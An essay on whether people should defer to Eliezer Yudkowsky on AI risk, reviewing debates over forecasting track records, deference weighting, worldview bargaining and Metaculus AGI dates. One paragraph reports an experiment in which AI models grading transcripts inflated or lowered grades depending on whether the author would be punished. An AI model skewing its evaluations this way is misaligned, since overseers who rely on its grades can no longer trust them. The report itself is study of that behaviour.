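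Other reviewers drew a different lesson from the same history. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, remarked on how dramatically Yudkowsky had changed his mind since the early 2000s. Transformer's *Book Review* likens him to a figure from Greek tragedy, who set out to build an artificial general intelligence, realised that it might be deadly and began warning people, but whose warnings made the technology more alluring. Garfinkel had listed Yudkowsky's early plans as a failed prediction, but Yudkowsky also gave up those plans, his life's project, because he had come to believe they were dangerous. A critic asking whether he can admit a large mistake should count that too. The reviewer for Arc was more favourable still, and thought that the world had been catching up with Yudkowsky's eccentric vision since ChatGPT.

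Critics may keep returning to the man because they have no agreed argument to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own critics accuse their company of helping to destroy the world, complained that people worried about AI have no standard argument or text that an opponent could answer. Those people do have a central figure, and attacking his reliability is an obvious substitute. A reviewer for The Argument refused to do this in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, because the only question that matters about a claim this large is whether it is correct.

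Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2025) discounts Yudkowsky and Soares more selectively. It recommends reading their book with Arthur C. Clarke's rule in mind, that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. On this rule, readers should take seriously what Yudkowsky and Soares say AI might do, and be sceptical when they dismiss a safety strategy as hopeless. The rule fits Yudkowsky's record better than a uniform discount would, since his clearest failures were about when things would happen, which the rule does not cover. Applying it would also considerably lower the estimated probability of doom, because a probability close to 100% requires every proposed safety strategy to fail.

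Some of the disputes from 2022 had hardly changed. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found Yudkowsky and Soares's book less coherent than their earlier work, and noted that most researchers who worry about AI now doubt that a single system will suddenly explode in intelligence. At least one critic, however, has had to revise his verdict publicly. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reposted review included a disclosure about a new experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that good grades would lead to punishment. The critic conceded that AI systems might be starting to want things.

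## The case for deferring to those who originate ideas

Ngo agreed with Garfinkel that some people leaned too heavily on Yudkowsky's views, but he still downvoted Garfinkel's post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. In a comment, he called it "transparently false" to conclude from a mixed record that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other smart person who has studied AI risk at length. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought Garfinkel's method would make almost any such thinker look bad.

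### Why a pioneer's record is usually mixed

Someone starting a new field has to work out which questions to ask, usually with little data and nobody to copy, whereas a weather forecaster answers much the same question every day and soon finds out whether the answer was right. Ngo thought that people who make big claims while starting a field will get some of them wrong. He also thought that if a critic couldn't write a post like Garfinkel's about some other researcher, it was almost entirely because that researcher had never made any big claims, in large part because they couldn't have produced the early insights.

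Ngo also thought that a few people produce most of the important new ideas, and that this is hard to see in hindsight. The case for worrying about AI looks fairly simple now, so it is hard for readers to imagine how much worse they would have been at inventing it, or how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position. Ngo concluded that most effective altruists, if they deferred carefully, would give Yudkowsky a good deal more weight than they did. This conclusion and his complaint that people leaned on Yudkowsky too heavily could both be right if some readers were copying Yudkowsky's probabilities while many more underrated him as a source of ideas.

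Scoring people on their public statements can also reward those who adjust their estimates towards everyone else's. If newcomers defer to such people because they sound sensible, and later newcomers defer to those newcomers, the same few opinions keep being repeated. Ngo feared that critics with cherry-picked examples would meanwhile downweight the people doing the original thinking "to oblivion". Another commenter worried that people with speculative ideas, who already risk their time and usually their money, would be less likely to try if one failure meant that nobody listened to their next idea.

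An invented example shows how much originality hurts a forecaster's score. Nora makes ten bold claims and gives each of them 90%. Tom follows conventional opinion and gives each of them 1%. Three come true. Nora's average Brier score is 0.57 and Tom's is 0.29 (lower is better), so Tom looks like a much better forecaster, although anyone who listened only to him would have missed all three. Nora lost because she was overconfident, since giving the same original claims 45% each would have earned her 0.23 and beaten Tom. Garfinkel could reply to Ngo that someone with original ideas is free to be less sure of them. Ngo could reply that a reader who knows Nora exaggerates can halve her numbers and still learn more from her than from Tom.

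Ngo's main evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas were good was that effective altruists had moved strongly toward his views over the previous decade. Ngo found this much more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. Its strength depends on why they moved, because people who adopted Yudkowsky's views out of trust in him don't provide independent evidence. One commenter pointed to Soares, who entered the field much later and put the chance of doom at about the same level as Yudkowsky did, for about the same reasons. Someone replied that Soares could hardly have become MIRI's director if he had disagreed.

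Christiano's agreement with Yudkowsky is better evidence. He had gone through Yudkowsky's claims, disputing many and accepting many others, and a critic who disagrees that often is unlikely to be agreeing out of loyalty. Ngo expected plenty of alignment researchers to accept the same claims Christiano did.

### The best person to listen to in 2010

Kokotajlo had drafted a similar comment before finding that Ngo had already made the point, but his claim was more specific. He wrote that from about 2004 to 2014, Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to about AGI and its risks, and that deferring to him would have been better than deferring to "literally anyone else". He still placed Yudkowsky in the top ten after 2014. Kokotajlo preferred that people think for themselves rather than split their deference between ten people, but he thought anyone who did split it that way and dropped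 Yudkowsky in 2014 would have missed important things.

The claim depends on who else people could have deferred to. A month earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's post, Kokotajlo recalled what people in those circles used to think. One camp expected that AGI would never arrive or never matter, and the median opinion was that it might matter but was 50 to 100 years away. Yudkowsky said it was very important and coming sooner than people thought. Kokotajlo presented this as his impression after about nine years of reading LessWrong.

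Elsewhere he compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned early about nuclear weapons. Szilard wrongly expected the Nazis to win the war, but he foresaw the bomb and its danger to humanity several years before anyone else. Someone who wanted to know about atomic bombs would have done well to ask him, despite his mistake about the war.

The choice of dates helps Yudkowsky because his two clearly failed forecasts, from 1999 and 2001, came before the decade starts. His low estimate of the computing power that AI would need falls within it, so a reader who deferred to him in 2010 would have been right to take AI seriously but would have underestimated the computing power needed to build it. Christiano gave a similarly mixed assessment in reply to Kokotajlo. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson on how optimistic to be about AI's progress, but that other claims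 of comparable importance "look quite bad".

Kokotajlo later qualified his claim several times. He decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better than Yudkowsky, even over twenty years. He then stressed that Yudkowsky seemed "pretty overconfident not just now but historically", and advised people to move towards Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them. They might think "we're probably doomed", but not that the chance of doom was 99%. A reader who starts at 20% and gives Yudkowsky's 99% a weight of one half in the weighted average ends up at about 60%, which is roughly what Kokotajlo had in mind. Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky didn't listen to other people or understand their positions well, so he thought readers should hear Yudkowsky's criticisms of others but not defer to him on those criticisms.

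Kokotajlo considered Yudkowsky's track record excellent. He wrote that if he wanted to warn people against deferring to Yudkowsky, he would instead cite Yudkowsky's arrogance, failure to explain some important views clearly, apparent bias towards pessimism and extreme probabilities. Separating these from the track record is strange, because a history of overconfidence is part of a track record. The separation makes sense if Kokotajlo was grading Yudkowsky on whether he pointed in the right direction and treating his exact numbers separately.

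Yudkowsky's advantage had also shrunk over time. Kokotajlo thought nobody else who had discussed these subjects for twenty years or more had as good a record. But he thought Bostrom, Shulman and maybe Gwern had matched Yudkowsky over the last ten years, and that arguably about a dozen people had done somewhat better over the last five. Garfinkel's advice was about whom to trust in 2022, and on that question he and Kokotajlo disagreed less than their comments suggest.

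### What being first is evidence of

Garfinkel replied that Ngo had answered a different question. He did not dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but he doubted that this made Yudkowsky's probabilities unusually reliable, and he saw no reason to give them more weight than those of other current researchers, including Ngo. For example, he said, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Nor would the first physicist to develop the many-worlds theory, if he were still alive, necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true.

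Garfinkel still thought people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, partly because they have usually thought about the subject for longest. But he also gave reasons for caution. Pioneers may become attached to their theories and want them to be both true and important. They may also have been early because they needed less evidence than other people to be convinced. If a hundred people each become convinced of a different neglected danger on weak evidence, and one danger turns out to be serious, the person who chose it will seem prescient despite having reasoned no better than the others.

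People who come round later have shown that they can change their minds, which a pioneer often hasn't. Garfinkel's example was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, who was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk, later took it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Garfinkel counted this in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement. Yudkowsky deserves some of the same credit for abandoning his early plans, though he changed his mind towards greater alarm.

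Garfinkel's distinction between good ideas and good probabilities seems right, and Ngo never really denied it. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for borrowing ideas, because there are so many possible ideas that a newcomer needs to know which to take seriously. A student looking for a research topic can use Yudkowsky's arguments without accepting his 99% estimate, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics seems to need the probability.

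### How much a deference weight changes a decision

Shah made this point on behalf of people who have to make decisions now, and called Ngo's position "overly research-centric". Ngo answered that few real decisions depend on whether a number is accurate. Suppose Yudkowsky's credences on his biggest claims are twice as high as they should be, such as 90% instead of 45%. This would ruin his score, perhaps enough to rank him below the median effective altruist. But a grantmaker in a field like AI alignment is already so uncertain that a factor of two in cost-effectiveness should rarely lead them to reject a grant they would otherwise make.

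Another commenter disagreed, saying such differences were crucial in many of the most important areas for grants. In nuclear policy, for instance, every strategy faces arguments that it could lead to a war or make one worse, so a modest change in the probabilities can turn a good grant into a harmful one. Ngo hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but in alignment he thought altruists shouldn't spend their time on anything whose expected benefits were less than twice its expected harms.

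Shah's main reply was that he and Yudkowsky differed by far more than a factor of two. In his biosecurity example, the 99.99% risk he attributed to Yudkowsky divides the value of the work by 10,000, while his own estimate of less than 50% divides it by less than two. They would also choose different introductory reading. Yudkowsky seemed very confident that much existing alignment research was useless, so Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical selection of papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher. Shah would put that chance above 50%.

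Shah's most extreme example was a hypothetical organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah had heard that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk of extinction by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field, fully funded, could reduce it by no more than 0.01 points. On those figures, helping Yudkowsky would be worth 1,000 times as much as all other alignment work. Shah thought it was worth 10 to 100 times less than the other work, so their estimates differed by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000.

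Shah noted that he had these figures second-hand and that people might have misremembered them. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much for his own research. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate of doom was about 95%, and that he gave numbers like 99.99% only "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims turned out to be too pessimistic. Even at 95%, work against pandemics would keep only 5% of its value, and Shah would still rate it more than ten times as highly as Yudkowsky did.

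Ngo then did his own calculation for the health organisation. He treated its value as depending mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims behind his research. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90%, Ngo gives them 10%, and every other researcher agrees with Ngo. A reader who gives Yudkowsky no special weight ends up at about 0.10. A more deferential reader assumes that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, halves his 90%, and gives the result 30% of the weight:

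0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

Going from almost no deference to a great deal therefore only doubles the organisation's value. Without the correction for overconfidence, the answer would be 0.34, still less than four times the starting figure.

Shah called Ngo's method "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". He compared it to deciding whether to treat children for intestinal worms or give the money to poor families through the charity GiveDirectly. If one person puts the chance that the case for deworming is right at 70% and another puts it at 50%, then by Ngo's method they disagree about its value by a factor of only 1.4. The method also seems to imply that no project can be more than about ten times as good as one its critics prefer, since even a supporter who puts the chance at 90% and a critic who puts it at 10% differ only by a factor of nine. It leaves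 out how much good each project does if it works, which two people can disagree about by a factor of a thousand.

Shah's large numbers also need correcting, because they come from comparing two people rather than two degrees of deference. A reader might put the chance of surviving AI at 50% and give Yudkowsky's 0.01% a weight of 30%. The combined chance of survival is then 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%, so for this reader pandemic work loses 30% of its value rather than 99.99%.

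Averaging works very differently when somebody claims an enormous benefit. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks the health organisation can reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and the rest of the alignment field by almost nothing, which are the figures Shah had heard for him, while everyone else thinks the field can reduce it by one point and the health organisation by 0.1. If Yudkowsky gets 10% of the weight, the health organisation's average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.09 points, and the rest of the field's is about 0.90. If he gets 5%, the field wins easily. So Shah was right that the exact weight can be decisive. But the example also makes averaging look like a poor method, since the option favoured by whoever makes the largest claim can win even if that person gets less than a tenth of the weight.

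### Letting worldviews bargain

Ngo and Shah meant different things by deference. Shah was combining people's answers one question at a time, while Ngo wanted to work out what each person's whole outlook recommends and then find a compromise between the recommendations. Ngo set out this theory in July, a few weeks after the argument began.

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) defines a worldview as anything whose opinions about the world can be determined without reference to another worldview, such as a scientific paradigm, a moral theory or one person's perspective. Ideally, people would merge all the worldviews they find credible into one. When they lack the time or understanding to do this, Ngo recommends that they combine plans instead of beliefs.

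He uses an application to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to illustrate the danger of combining beliefs. One adviser thinks the applicant will very likely get in and then regret going. Another thinks the applicant has almost no chance but would love it there. Suppose the first gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there if admitted, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each then thinks the chance of ending up happy at MIT is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the applicant averages their answers to each question, both chances become 50%, and the chance of ending up happy at MIT becomes 25%. That is almost three times either adviser's estimate, even though both would say not to put much effort into applying.

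The applicant could avoid the mistake by averaging only the two final answers. Ngo accepts this but thinks people who defer usually average question by question, citing Garfinkel as an example. Averaging final answers also causes problems when they are estimates of value. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change that person's choices, but it gives them 1,000 times as much influence over the average. A worldview that assigns a vast payoff to a very unlikely outcome could determine every decision, much as the health organisation did with 10% of the weight.

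Ngo's alternative resembles a parliament. Each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to how useful its advice has been. The delegates decide which choices matter most to them and give up influence over the rest. Ngo expected that Yudkowsky's delegate would not get all the biosecurity money moved into AI, but would win some of the time spent teaching the most promising new researchers. Holding a separate majority vote on every question would not work, because one majority might favour a secretive laboratory while another voted to publish everything the laboratory discovered. Nobody has worked out in general how the delegates should negotiate, and Ngo thought it plausible that nobody ever will.

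On this model, he argued, people's behaviour should not change much when they change how far they defer to Yudkowsky. If there were only two options, one delegate's gain would be another's loss, but there are millions, so the delegates can usually find a plan that gives each of them most of what it cares about. Ngo, who gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of maybe 15% or 20%, was happy to fund some expensive ideas that looked good on that worldview, provided they did little harm according to others. Shah had suggested a few, such as paying relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously considering the arguments.

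Shah agreed that this was a reasonable model of deference and that most of his calculations made little sense under it, but he still thought the weights were important. Cutting a worldview's share from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a fifth of all the resources away from it. Every delegate wants more money and people's time, so one delegate's gain is roughly another's loss. Bargaining stops delegates from wasting resources by working against each other, but it doesn't increase the total they have to spend.

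Ngo replied that doubling Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20% would make little difference to alignment, because nobody at the time knew how to use more funding. He said it would matter if the community were allocating people, but he preferred people to act on strong views of their own. Shah pointed out that somebody still has to introduce newcomers to the subject. In his example, an organiser tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to send each newcomer down Yudkowsky's track, so raising the chance from 10% to 20% doubles the number of people who end up working on that research. The share would also affect whether organisers look for machine-learning engineers or mathematicians, and what the community asks politicians to do. Shah had the better of the argument because, although a good compromise can remove a lot of conflict, a student who spends three years on one research agenda can't spend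 them on another.

One critic of Ngo's essay thought the approach was a step in the wrong direction because it doesn't examine how each worldview produces its advice. The critic argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, and that someone who finds two of them in conflict over alignment should look at where each has worked before and why one might fail here, or admit to not knowing which is wrong. Ngo agreed that this is better for anyone able to do it, but his method was for people who have to act before they can do so. In the end, the critic suspected that the two of them mostly agreed.

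### Predictions as a guide to advice

If deference means following advice, we should measure how good someone's past advice was. Accurate predictions are only indirect evidence of this. In the discussion with Shah, Ngo imagined that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had correctly predicted that computing power would drive AI progress, but only because he believed that everything is predetermined and individuals can't change the future. His forecasts would have been excellent, but he would have had no idea what anybody should do. Ngo points out a similar weakness in the rule "don't believe extreme claims". The rule is right much more often than it is wrong, but the few extreme claims that turn out to be true may matter more than all the others together.

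Bad calibration, on the other hand, may not make advice much worse. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend working on it, and so will someone who gives it 50%. Ngo therefore suggests judging past predictions mainly by whether they were novel and pointed in the right direction, and much less by whether the probabilities were exact. This would favour Yudkowsky on the importance of AI, but less on his forecasts of dates, since someone who expects a technology by 2010 may rush into plans that make no sense if it is fifty years away.

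Shah thought that past advice would be the best guide if people could measure it, but that they mostly can't. Thinkers state many beliefs that a critic can check, but they give much less advice whose results anyone can see. The sample is also biased, because the people whose advice seems to have worked are the ones everyone has heard of. Ngo concedes some of this in the essay. Someone who gets advice about a dozen careers may enter only one, leaving the rest of the advice untested, whereas anyone can look back and check a dozen predictions. It is also hard to tell good advice from luck, because history happens only once.

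Yudkowsky's own advice shows the difficulty. Ngo thought its effect was easy to judge, because it mainly led people to start technical work on alignment much earlier, which he considered clearly good. Shah agreed that the effect was probably positive, but was unsure about a lot of it. Several machine-learning researchers had dismissed the subject to him as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Many people now working on alignment might have come to it anyway, through Bostrom's book or talks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric might also have led people to focus on the wrong problems.

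The two then gave rough scores out of ten to several ways of choosing whom to defer to. Some cells are empty because they did not rate exactly the same things.

| What to look at | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | – |
| Calibration | – | – | 2, or 1 if direction is already known |
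| Being right about the direction | – | – | 3 |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely impact of past advice | 1 | 7 | – |

Ngo rated calibration so low partly because overconfidence is common even among top experts who understand their field very well. People who get a lot done also have other reasons to sound sure, such as persuading others to work with them or resisting pressure to conform. He also suspected that the best-calibrated people are often those who always adjust to everyone else's opinion, and who may understand the subject badly themselves. Shah agreed that being right about the direction is a better guide than calibration. By "stated beliefs" he meant how reasonable a person's views look overall, given what others thought at the time.

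Ngo and Shah differed most over coherence. Ngo thought that a few people have most of the impact and that they often need strong, coherent views to do it. He also thought that historical evidence can refute a coherent view more easily than a muddled one, so coherent views that survive deserve some trust. Shah rated coherence 7 out of 10 as a guide to impact across the general population but only 2 among experts, because he thought almost everyone called an expert is already coherent enough. Ngo replied that experts often become incoherent outside their usual subject. As an example, he recalled the economist Tyler Cowen saying in an interview that the most valuable cause was banning alcohol, apparently on the basis of personal intuition.

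The argument over takeoff speeds gives Shah some support. Yudkowsky and Christiano had detailed, coherent and incompatible accounts of how AI would develop, and by 2022 neither thought events had refuted the other's. A newcomer looking for coherence would have found it in both accounts.

Shah advised combining all of these clues by intuition, since any one of them can mislead. Ngo didn't mind people checking old predictions, as long as they remembered that the goal was to find out whose advice to follow. Neither wanted to settle the matter with a formula, and Shah said that nobody should "literally calculate a Brier score" to decide whom to defer to.

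## The case that only scored forecasts make a track record

Ngo and Shah disagreed about how to weigh old predictions, but both were willing to judge predictions written in ordinary prose. A month earlier, Jotto999, who had forecast on more than a thousand Metaculus questions, had argued that nobody should get credit as a forecaster for such predictions. On this view, even Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI don't count as a forecasting record, because they leave too much room to decide afterwards what he meant.

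### What a forecaster has to write down

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble in the markets, insists that nobody can predict when a recession will come, and takes credit whenever share prices fall. If prices rise, the pundit can say the trouble is still coming, and most people will have forgotten the warning anyway. Jotto999 therefore requires forecasters to register their forecasts in advance, word them so clearly that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

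Two examples from the comments show what these rules exclude. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that a computer beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The commenter counted this as a successful prediction because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Go champions in 2016 and he thought the field's successes had come faster from about then. Jotto999 replied that nobody could score "a sign of real progress". The remark also came up only because the commenter remembered it 17 years later, and nobody mentioned what else Yudkowsky had predicted at the party. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year, which has a date and a clear result but is only one trade.

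Several effective altruists had told Jotto999 that AGI forecasts carry no such risk of ambiguity, because everyone will know AGI when it arrives. The post calls this wild overconfidence. Even Metaculus's AGI question, which was written to be scored, had ambiguities that could have stopped it from resolving, and the forecaster Matthew Barnett had to propose clearer wording.

In the post, Jotto999 first wrote that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky hadn't said this in any of the quotations, and Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Yudkowsky came closest to saying it in his 2021 reply to Christiano, where he said that he "came off better than Robin Hanson", which people still dispute, and suggested how Christiano could start producing "a track record like this". "Implied" is enough for the post's argument,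 since Yudkowsky was offering past successes as a reason to take him seriously. But the slip is a small example of the problem the post describes, because even a critic who was paying close attention turned a loose remark into a stronger one.

### The Metaculus dates of April and May 2022

The quarrel started with two remarks Yudkowsky made about Metaculus that spring. The site had one question about "weakly general" AI, which required a single system to do four tasks, and another about a more capable general AI. Ryan Carey, commenting on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), warned that AI could already almost do all four tasks, and that a system that managed them still couldn't automate all human work. In early April the community's median date for the weak version moved from about 2042 to 2036. Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), suggested that the cause was new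 results, including DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and the language model PaLM. A commenter on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines so* (2022) reported that the median for the more capable version was 2045 as of 20 April.

On 18 April Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) means spending your life watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus forecasters might give a saner answer if they predicted what the site's forecast would be in three years. DeepMind then released Gato, and the forecast date moved earlier again. On 12 May he wrote that people had waited for "an obvious whack on the head" to tell them what they could have worked out for themselves, and said that he hadn't updated.

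Yudkowsky was relying on a real principle. A forecaster who follows the rules of probability can't expect to become more confident later:

today's credence = the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely each one is

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate. If good news would raise it to 60%, bad news must lower it to 20%, because 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. If she is sure the news will raise her estimate, she should raise it today. A forecast that keeps moving the same way suggests the forecaster has been ignoring something.

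The principle is harder to apply to Metaculus, because it applies to one person's probability for a fixed event, while Metaculus reported the median date of a changing crowd. A median date can move predictably without anybody making a mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year has a median about 13 or 14 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still 13 or 14 years away, so the date has moved a year later. Around the April shift, about 60 new forecasters also joined the weak question within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by roughly a fifth, so part of the change may have come from new arrivals rather than from existing forecasters changing their minds.

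The date hadn't been moving in one direction either. Greg Colbourn, another commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted that it had stood at 2032 in August 2020 and risen to 2047 by October 2021 before it fell again. In 2021, the forecasters appeared to be growing more relaxed about AI. They weren't moving steadily towards Yudkowsky's position, though he might fairly call the later dates foolish.

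Gato could also surprise a sensible forecaster without showing anything new about what AI could do. David Johnston, who had forecasts on the weak question, explained under Jotto999's post that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. If nobody did, the question might stay open long after the skills existed. Gato combined them, so he moved his date eight years earlier. Kokotajlo still sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published in the previous few years. A commenter on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* also thought Gato was about what past progress implied, and that people should have been alarmed already.

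### Whether Yudkowsky predicted the change

Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 in the comments. He argued that his April remark had implicitly predicted that Metaculus would move again within three years, and it had moved by about as much within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and rebuked Jotto999 for leaving it out.

Eli Tyre replied that this missed the point of the post. He argued that if Metaculus had not moved in three years, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and more probably he and everyone else would have forgotten the tweet. Tyre took no position on whether such remarks should ever count. He objected that Yudkowsky had defended exactly the kind of prediction the post had criticized as too easy to reinterpret, without answering the reasons it gave.

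A commenter called artifex accepted the prediction for the sake of argument and asked how impressive it was. The Metaculus date for general AI was so volatile that artifex put an 80% chance on it moving five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance on it moving five years later. Both happened. The median moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and was back to March 2038 when artifex returned to the thread.

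Predicting one of these moves correctly earns little credit. Suppose Yudkowsky would have given an earlier date a 95% chance and an ordinary Metaculus user would have given it 80%. The Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour is then 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, so a reader who began by trusting them equally would now give Yudkowsky 54% of the weight. Even that figure is generous to him, because he never stated the 95%.

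Jotto999 also pointed out that Yudkowsky was treating other people's forecasts as the outcome. Yudkowsky had written that he had again understated his position compared with "what the reality turns out to be", but only the community's opinion had changed. The forecasts can't be checked until the two questions resolve, and neither has. In 2026 Metaculus put the weak version at September 2027 and the more capable one at November 2030. Both dates are much earlier than they were in April 2022, which favours Yudkowsky's sense of the direction but doesn't show how accurate his timing was, since he never gave dates.

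### Reasons for not giving numbers

Yudkowsky explained in 2021 why he avoided naming years. He thought naming them harmed clear thinking, feared that his spoken probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and worried about other people's mental health. But he conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050".

Jotto999 replied that stating probabilities is a skill that improves with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his forecasting research. People who never test their intuitions can't know whether those intuitions are better than the probabilities they would state. Jotto999 also thought it unlikely that Yudkowsky, who wrote "Death with Dignity", was withholding a date to spare his readers' feelings.

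The alignment researcher adamShimi offered a better defence. He first argued that Yudkowsky had enough evidence to be pessimistic but too little to name a date, and Jotto999 answered that an uncertain forecaster should give a wider distribution. adamShimi replied that some beliefs are too complicated to turn into a distribution that can be entered on a website, but can still support honest conclusions such as "sooner than most people think". Giving an exact answer in this position is like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution. Widening the distribution doesn't avoid this, because a wide distribution is still only one distribution, and adamShimi was describing people who can't honestly choose between several.

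Researchers could state only the part of a forecast they are sure of. "At least a 50% chance by 2045" leaves the rest of the distribution open, and anyone can score it once 2045 arrives. If AGI has come by then, its Brier score is 0.25 or better, while a 30% forecast scores 0.49. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" lacked only an exact year to be a forecast of this sort. Bensinger treated it as weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, and thought that most of what anyone knows comes from small updates like this one.

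Other defenders thought Yudkowsky had more to lose than gain from public forecasting. A commenter called lc argued that if his dates were right everyone would be dead, and if they were wrong his opponents would use them to paint him as a crank. Someone replied that his name was already synonymous with AI doom, and that a person known for intellectual transparency should let people find his mistakes. In another comment, lc had argued almost the opposite, that people would learn more from regular Metaculus forecasts than from a $1,000 bet because Yudkowsky had a reputation to lose.

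Keeping up a scored record also takes time. A commenter named MondSemmel complained that Metaculus penalized users who didn't keep updating their forecasts and sometimes gave points for forecasting at all, whatever the answer. Jotto999's results support part of this complaint. Jotto999 put little effort into most of those 1,114 forecasts, didn't revise them later, and did worse than the community on average points per question. But on questions about to close, Jotto999 usually did slightly better than the community median. The same person could therefore look better or worse than the crowd depending on which statistic a reader chose. Jotto999 recommended comparing a forecaster's score with the community's score on the same questions at the moment of forecasting. Readers still have to interpret scored forecasts, but they all have the same numbers to work from.

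Scored forecasts can also be about the wrong things. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives examples from a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters predicted how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. Few decisions depend on the answers. Another commenter imagined someone in 1970 who predicted that future progress would be in computers and not rockets. That prediction would have been right and very useful, but it is hard to turn into one question with fixed rules. Jotto999 suggested a basket of questions, such as how many people would own a computer and how many would have flown in a rocket. That would have worked in 1970 if someone had been willing to write all the questions.

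### Better judgement and a better record

Kokotajlo thought Jotto999 was confusing Yudkowsky's opinion of his own reasoning with his opinion of his forecasting record. He said Yudkowsky probably believed that he reasoned better than most Metaculus users, but would have to be "pretty delusional" to believe that his record was better, since he hardly had one. Kokotajlo thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical ones on Metaculus, but he expected to do worse than the site on most other subjects and claimed no great record on either. This is consistent, but a stranger has no way to check whether either man is right about himself. Kokotajlo accepted this, and said that outsiders who didn't know the literature could reasonably defer to Metaculus instead of to him or Yudkowsky.

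Bensinger defended Yudkowsky in a similar way, arguing that Yudkowsky had said Metaculus was wrong about one very difficult question, which doesn't require a general gift for forecasting. Christiano called this an unreasonable description of the dispute. Yudkowsky had told him that people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the sort of person who "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky had also said many times that he predicted better than others and that this was a reason to dismiss their arguments. Kokotajlo's distinction is a defence for someone who privately trusts their own judgement, but not for someone who uses that judgement to tell other people that their methods fail.

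The post goes further and argues that skill at ordinary forecasting is some evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Jotto999 imagines two groups, one that shows good calibration on three-year AI questions and one that doesn't. Both may be hopeless over 30 years, but if anyone does well, it will more likely be someone from the first group. In the comments, Jotto999 used this argument to reject extinction estimates near 99%, which came largely from people with no demonstrated calibration. To Jotto999, these estimates looked too high by a factor of about 1,000 in odds, roughly the difference between 10% and 99%. MondSemmel asked for evidence that calibrated forecasters are any good at estimating the chance of extinction, but there was none, and there could hardly be any.

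There is now some evidence about AI progress, and it doesn't favour the general forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd formally forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

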